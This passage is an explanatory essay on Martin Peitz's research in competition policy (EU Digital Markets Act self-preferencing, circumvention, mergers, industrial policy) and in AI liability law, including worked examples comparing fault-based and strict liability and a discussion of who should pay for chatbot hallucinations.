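The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 goes further than section 19a. Once the Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper", a list of commands and prohibitions applies automatically, including a ban on self-preferencing in rankings. In *How to Apply the Self-Preferencing Prohibition in the DMA* (2023), Peitz advises the Commission to pursue self-preferencing that probably makes markets harder to enter and harms consumers in the long run, rather than enforce the ban mechanically. A platform acting for its customers would rank its own product first if that product were better.

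Other economists, Luís Cabral and colleagues, suggested a stricter rule in 2021 that would make any discrimination against outside sellers unlawful, though they admitted that it would be hard to implement. Peitz's approach also faces a legal objection, because the Act deliberately excludes the "efficiency defence", in which a firm argues that a practice does more good than harm. Peitz replies that he is using economics to work out what counts as self-preferencing, not to excuse it. The distinction makes sense, but it may be hard to draw in practice. For example, Amazon could show that shoppers prefer items it delivers itself, and the Commission would have to decide whether this means that ranking those items highly is not self-preferencing, or is merely an efficiency defence. Peitz also admits that bias is hard to detect when a self-learning algorithm sets the ranking.

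The paper draws on *The Prohibition of Self-Preferencing in the DMA* (2022), which Peitz wrote for CERRE. The Commission and 15 CERRE members supported that project or gave input. The members included Apple, Google and Meta, their competitors Spotify and DuckDuckGo, and several regulators.

A gatekeeper that has to give up one practice will look for another with the same result. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, propose a test for such evasion. Suppose a booking site used to forbid hotels from offering cheaper rooms elsewhere. The Act bans that clause, so the site starts to rank hotels lower in its search results if they offer cheaper rooms elsewhere. The Commission would first ask what the ban was meant to achieve, presumably to let hotels compete on price through other channels. It would then examine the effects of the new ranking. If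 hotels raise their prices elsewhere to keep their position, the Commission would finally decide whether the outcome is the same as under the old clause. If it is, the site has circumvented the ban.

Franck and Peitz address the concern that their test brings back the slow case-by-case analysis the Act was supposed to replace. They answer that it leaves the original bans untouched and applies only to the Act's rule against circumvention. The test also doesn't let firms plead efficiency. They add that the rule should not normally cover a general increase in fees or a complete change of business model, even if the effect is similar. These limits keep the test manageable but leave gatekeepers an expensive way out.

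Because the German and EU rules overlap, companies may face different demands in different countries. When they wrote about section 19a, Franck and Peitz expected this and thought national authorities would ignore the cost. In *Implementing and Enforcing the EU's Digital Gatekeeper Regulation*, Franck (2025) discusses how section 19a can complement the EU rules.

### Mergers and industrial policy

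Franck and Peitz also noted in 2021 that Germany had not updated its merger rules for digital platforms. A large platform can buy a small rival whose sales are too low to trigger a merger review. They thought firms under section 19a should have to report planned acquisitions, as gatekeepers would under the EU proposal. The Commission was then inviting member states to refer such deals to it even when they could not review the deals themselves. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against that practice in September 2024, which makes the gap they identified more serious.

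Peitz's later work on mergers also deals with wider political aims. EconPapers lists *Geopolitical Risks and Prudential Merger Control* (2024) and *Innovation in EU Merger Control* (2026), which covers how mergers can harm or help innovation. It also lists a short German commentary from 2024 on Mario Draghi's "errors of reasoning" about telecommunications. Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report that year urging the EU to become more competitive.

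*Aligning Competition Policy and Industrial Policy in the EU* (Duso and Peitz, 2026) examines how competition policy should respond to trade conflicts, geopolitical tension and climate change. Tomaso Duso, of the German Institute for Economic Research in Berlin, and Peitz accept Draghi's view that industrial policy, in which governments support chosen industries or technologies, can make the EU more competitive and resilient. They recommend adapting competition policy to make more room for such aims, and set out options for lawmakers and authorities where the aims conflict.

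Fiona Scott Morton, a former chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, had rejected the idea of a conflict in Bruegel's *The three pillars of effective European Union competition policy* (2024). She argues that competition is a source of competitiveness and that industrial policy should promote it. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since she is defending industrial policy that favours competition. The disagreement matters most where a government wants to protect a single national supplier, because doing so may make supply more secure but reduce competition.

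## What does Peitz argue about liability for harm caused by AI?

Peitz, Buiten and de Streel ask how much the companies that make AI systems and the people who use them should do to prevent harm. They asked the same question about companies in their study of hosting platforms, where the harm is caused by the platforms' users. They published their work on AI as a CERRE report in 2021, a discussion paper in 2022 and an article in *Computer Law & Security Review* in April 2023. In the article, they assess two laws on the subject that the European Commission had proposed by then.

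The mathematical models resemble those in Peitz's other work, so they are probably his main contribution, but all three authors signed the whole text. The page for the launch event, CERRE's *Liability rules for the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists Buiten and de Streel as speakers but not Peitz.

In the article, Buiten and colleagues disclose "support and/or input" from BEUC, the European Commission, Google and Vodafone. Only Google and Vodafone were sponsors. Daniel Schönberger, Google's head of legal for Switzerland and Austria, spoke at the launch. Buiten and colleagues also cite his academic article on AI in healthcare.

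### Why victims may struggle to win a claim

Buiten and colleagues find three gaps in the existing rules: it can be hard to establish fault, prove causation, and divide responsibility between the producer, who makes the system, and the operator, who owns or uses it.

Fault is hard to establish because an operator may be unable to foresee what the system will do. Suppose a doctor follows a program's advice and prescribes a drug that harms the patient. If the program was certified and widely used, and the mistake was not obvious, the doctor may not have been careless, and the patient may get no compensation from him.

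Making doctors pay damages more often could deter them from using useful tools. Cancer-detection software rarely misses a tumour, but it flags many healthy cells. A doctor who overrules it may have to justify the decision, and if he is wrong, the patient can point to the warning. A doctor who never used the software avoids both problems. The three therefore want the law to leave doctors no worse off for using a proven tool than for doing without it.

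A robot vacuum cleaner that burned down an American house in 2019 illustrates the other two gaps. It clung to a floor heater and caught fire. To prove causation, an owner might have to show whether the fault lay in the original programming, in later training or in something about the room. Even then, the producer could reply that the owner should not have run the robot near a heater, although people buy such robots so that they don't have to watch them.

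The three doubt that forcing companies to explain their algorithms would solve these problems. Courts already decide cases about medicines with the help of experts, and a system that is easier to explain may perform worse. They also expect AI to be safer overall than what it replaces, so rules that discourage its use could lead to more accidents.

Peitz and his two co-authors worry more about partly autonomous systems, because people stop paying attention. A driver who died in a Tesla in 2018, for example, was playing a game on his phone. In 2021 they described highly autonomous applications as very rare. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have since become common. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) reports growing doubt among scholars that law designed for human decisions can deal with the harm agents cause.

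### One firm and a rare accident

The three start with a single firm to compare fault-based and strict liability. Suppose the firm's AI system protects personal data, and a break-in would cause harm (X) of 1 million euros. If the firm took the level of care that is best for society, the probability of a break-in (p*) would be 1%. The firm took less care, so the actual probability (p0) was 5%.

After a break-in, the firm pays the full million under strict liability. Under their version of fault-based liability, it pays only for the part of the risk that its carelessness added, which is four of the five percentage points:

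((p0 − p*) / p0) × X = (4/5) × €1,000,000 = €800,000.

This is a stylised rule. Where a court can observe fault directly, the victim normally receives full damages.

Both rules give the firm the same incentive to be careful. Before any accident, it expects to pay 50,000 euros under strict liability (5% of 1 million) and 40,000 under the fault rule (5% of 800,000). If it lowers the risk to 4%, these amounts fall to 40,000 and 30,000. The firm saves 10,000 euros under either rule, which is also what society saves, so it will reduce the risk if doing so costs less than that.

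If C(1 − p0) is the cost of care, the firm minimises p0X + C(1 − p0) under strict liability and (p0 − p*)X + C(1 − p0) under the fault rule. The two differ only by p*X, which the firm cannot change, so under both rules it chooses the risk at which X = C′(1 − p0).

The fault rule is harder to apply because the court has to know both probabilities. If a firm has sold thousands of devices that fail independently, the court can count the failures. But a break-in that affects every customer at the same time may happen only once in a firm's lifetime, and the court can't tell from a single event whether the risk was 1% or 5%. If the court wrongly thought 3% was acceptable, the firm would have no reason to go lower. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm. Buiten and colleagues therefore prefer strict liability for rare failures that affect many people together.

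They argue that strict liability can deter useful innovation. In this example, even a firm that takes the best possible care expects to pay 10,000 euros in damages under strict liability. Suppose it would make a profit of 6,000 euros before damages, and its product would also save other people 20,000 euros by preventing accidents. The firm would lose 4,000 euros and stay out of the market, and society would miss a net gain of 16,000 euros. Without the benefit to others, the product would do more harm than good, and strict liability would rightly keep it off the market, while the fault rule would let it in.

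The three suggest that strict liability strengthens the case for public support of innovation. They also note that liability can encourage innovation, since firms develop safer designs and customers trust them more. Another weakness of strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful.

### When two parties could have prevented the accident

Many AI products depend on several companies, and a court may not be able to tell which one was careless. Peitz and his two co-authors consider two extreme cases, and in both the simplest rule is to split the damages equally.

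In one case, care by either the producer or the operator is enough. Suppose either could run a safety check for 15,000 euros that would cut the risk of a million-euro accident from 5% to 3%. The check reduces expected harm by 20,000 euros, so one of them should run it. But if each pays half the damages, each would save only 10,000 euros by running the check, so neither does. It would be better to make one of them fully liable. If the other could run the check more cheaply, they could agree by contract that it will do so.

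In the other case, both parties have to take care, as when a self-driving car needs both reliable sensors and sound software. The three give the example of the Boeing 737 Max, where a faulty sensor reading triggered the software that brought the planes down. Suppose each party must spend 8,000 euros to cut the risk from 5% to 3%. With damages split equally, each saves 10,000 euros in expected damages by taking care, but only if the other does too. A party that expects the other to be careless would therefore not spend the money, so the result may be that both take care or that neither does.

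Buiten and colleagues recognise this coordination problem. They suggest that parties should be able to prove their care in court, and that a party without proof should be fully liable. But they then argue that parties who can choose how much to spend will always spend too little, and they support this with a footnote that appears in both the report and the discussion paper.

The footnote contains a mistake. If each party spends c, the total cost to society is p(c)X + 2c, which is lowest when p′(c)X + 2 = 0, or

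p′(c)X/2 + 1 = 0.

A party that pays for its own care and half the harm has a cost of p(c)X/2 + c, if the other party spends at least as much on care. This cost is lowest under the same condition. The three give the condition for society as p′(c)X + 1 = 0, which counts only one party's spending.

An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose that when each party spends c thousand euros, expected harm in thousands is 50 − 6c + c²/4:

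| Each party spends | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Cost to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €50,000 | €50,000 | €25,000 |
| €4,000 | €30,000 | €38,000 | €19,000 |
| €8,000 | €18,000 | €34,000 | €17,000 |
| €10,000 | €15,000 | €35,000 | €17,500 |

Each party's cost is half the cost to society, so spending 8,000 euros each is best for everyone. The footnote's condition would give 10,000. The parties may still spend less than 8,000 each, because neither gains by spending more than the other. Any equal amount from zero to 8,000 is stable, so they face a coordination problem.

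The three conclude that ordinary compensation is not enough and that courts may need to award punitive damages. But when the parties are alike, higher damages are unnecessary and wouldn't solve the coordination problem. If the sensor maker does nothing, the software developer's spending is wasted no matter how large the penalty is.

Higher damages can help when the parties' costs differ. Suppose that care costs one party 4,000 euros and the other 14,000, and again reduces expected harm by 20,000. With an equal split, the second party would save only 10,000, so it would not take care. The three propose charging each party for all of the added risk. With probabilities of 5% and 3%, each would pay 400,000 euros after an accident. Each would then have 20,000 euros at stake (5% of 400,000), enough to justify spending 14,000. The total of 800,000 would still be less than the harm, but the court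 would again have to know both probabilities.

### What the three recommend

Under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, producers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The directive was written for tangible goods, so it covers software on a DVD but may not cover the same software as a download. Peitz and his two co-authors want it to cover both, since the risks are the same.

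Peitz and his two co-authors don't want to treat every accident as proof of a defect, because even a well-made system will sometimes cause harm. If producers of fully autonomous products had to pay for every accident, they would probably stop describing them as fully autonomous and add long lists of warnings. The co-authors would instead look at the failure rate of the whole fleet that runs on the same algorithm. A self-driving car might hit a white truck that any human would have seen, even if its fleet crashes far less often than human drivers do.

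They do not say what failure rate is acceptable. The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, whom they cite, warns that this approach could make every algorithm except the safest one count as defective. Buiten (2023), in *Product Liability for Defective AI*, proposes a risk-utility test, which generally means weighing the harm a safer design would prevent against the cost of that design. This could address Wagner's concern, because a slightly less safe product would pass if the cost of improving it outweighed the harm prevented.

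Peitz and his two co-authors would lower the standard of proof victims must meet and perhaps make producers disclose evidence. They reject a full reversal of the burden of proof in product liability because it would shift too much risk to producers. But in the 2021 report they call a reversal "prudent" for AI in healthcare, and they don't explain why medical products should be different. They left the healthcare case study out of the discussion paper.

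They would keep operators liable too, because operators decide when to use a system, supervise it, install updates and benefit from it. To clarify the operator's duties, they suggest "autonomy labels", like the energy labels on fridges, that show how much supervision a product needs.

They would consider strict liability for operators only in particular sectors. For instance, lawmakers could extend the rules for cars to drones. A general rule for "high-risk" AI would lead to disputes about what counts as AI and what counts as high-risk, and the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Such a rule would also disrupt national law, since France already makes the keeper of almost any object strictly liable, while Germany does so only for a few, such as motor vehicles. These are good practical reasons, but they lead to a more cautious policy than the one-firm model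 suggests. Rare failures that affect many people can also occur in sectors without special rules.

### What the EU did

The European Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. The latter had no precedent in EU legislation, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI liability in Europe* (2022).

The EU adopted the revised directive, 2024/2853, in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It matches several of the recommendations:

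| Recommendation | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|
| Count software as a product | Covers software, including AI systems, but not free open-source software supplied outside a business |
| Hold producers liable for missing safety updates | Does so while the product is under the producer's control |
| Make proof easier | Lets courts order disclosure, and presume a defect or causation in some difficult cases |
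| Judge defects by a fleet's failure rate | Keeps the test of the safety people are entitled to expect |

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue under national fault rules. If the victim showed a breach of a duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output, and the defendant could have tried to rebut that presumption. The Future of Life Institute (2023) distinguishes this from a full reversal of the burden of proof, in which the victim would not have to prove anything. Member states could have kept rules that were better for victims.

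The proposal's rules on proof were close to what the three wanted, but it covered AI in every sector, whereas they wanted common rules only where the EU already had safety rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still largely governs operators' liability. This fits the three's preference for limited harmonisation, but victims still face the difficulties of proof that the three described.

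None of this shows that the three influenced the legislation. Commission officials took part in discussions of the report, and one from the justice department spoke at its launch. But Buiten and colleagues acknowledge that an expert group appointed by the Commission had already recommended in 2019 that product liability cover software in any form.

### The case for broader strict liability

In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for operators of high-risk AI. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, went further by recommending strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI, and a reversed burden of proof for all other AI.

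General-purpose systems are a problem for the sector-by-sector approach because they don't belong to any one sector. The same chatbot can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question. The three wrote in 2021 that a court or lawmaker would have to assess the risk of a general-purpose device separately for each use. This is hardly practical for a system with thousands of uses, and the institute has the better argument on this point. But the three reasonably object to making developers pay for all harm, because developers do not control how people use their systems.

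Compulsory insurance could ensure that victims receive compensation even if the company goes bankrupt, but Peitz and his co-authors object that it would give companies less reason to prevent accidents. Their model also suggests that the failures for which they favour strict liability are among the hardest to insure, because insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, and one faulty update could cause thousands of accidents at once.

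Sarel, who uses ChatGPT as a test case, also criticises the EU's approach, but because sorting AI by level of risk does not match the distinctions that matter in the economics of liability, such as whether victims can also take precautions and whether anyone knows the risks in advance. This criticism supports the doubts of Peitz and his two co-authors about a general category of high-risk AI.

### Who should pay for hallucinations?

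Chatbots sometimes give false but convincing answers, known as hallucinations. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) use a mathematical model to ask whether the developer or the operator should pay when someone relies on such an answer and harms a third party.

In their model, an AI system advises an operator, such as a doctor or an architect, on whether a risky activity is safe. If the system has sound information 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, it is right in 90% of cases, because half of its guesses are correct. The operator can pay to check the answer, which reveals some but not all hallucinations.

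If the operator is liable, he has the right incentives to check and to decide whether to go ahead. But the developer then has no reason to spend money on accuracy, because the operator cannot see how much the developer has spent. When care by either party is enough, Buiten and colleagues suggest making one party liable and letting it bargain with the other, but an operator cannot easily bargain over an investment he cannot observe.

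If the developer is liable, it has a reason to improve the system, but the operator has less reason to check it. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability is better only when getting the operator to check is essential. Once the technology is accurate enough not to need checking, the developer should be liable. Buiten and colleagues also expect liability to move towards producers as systems become more autonomous, but De Chiara and colleagues give a more precise condition for when it should.

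Developer liability can also make operators use AI less, even though someone else would pay for its mistakes. A doctor who knows that he will have little incentive to check the system's answers may avoid it altogether, because a wrong diagnosis would still damage his reputation. Better technology can also make things worse for a time, if operators stop checking before the system is accurate enough to be used unchecked.
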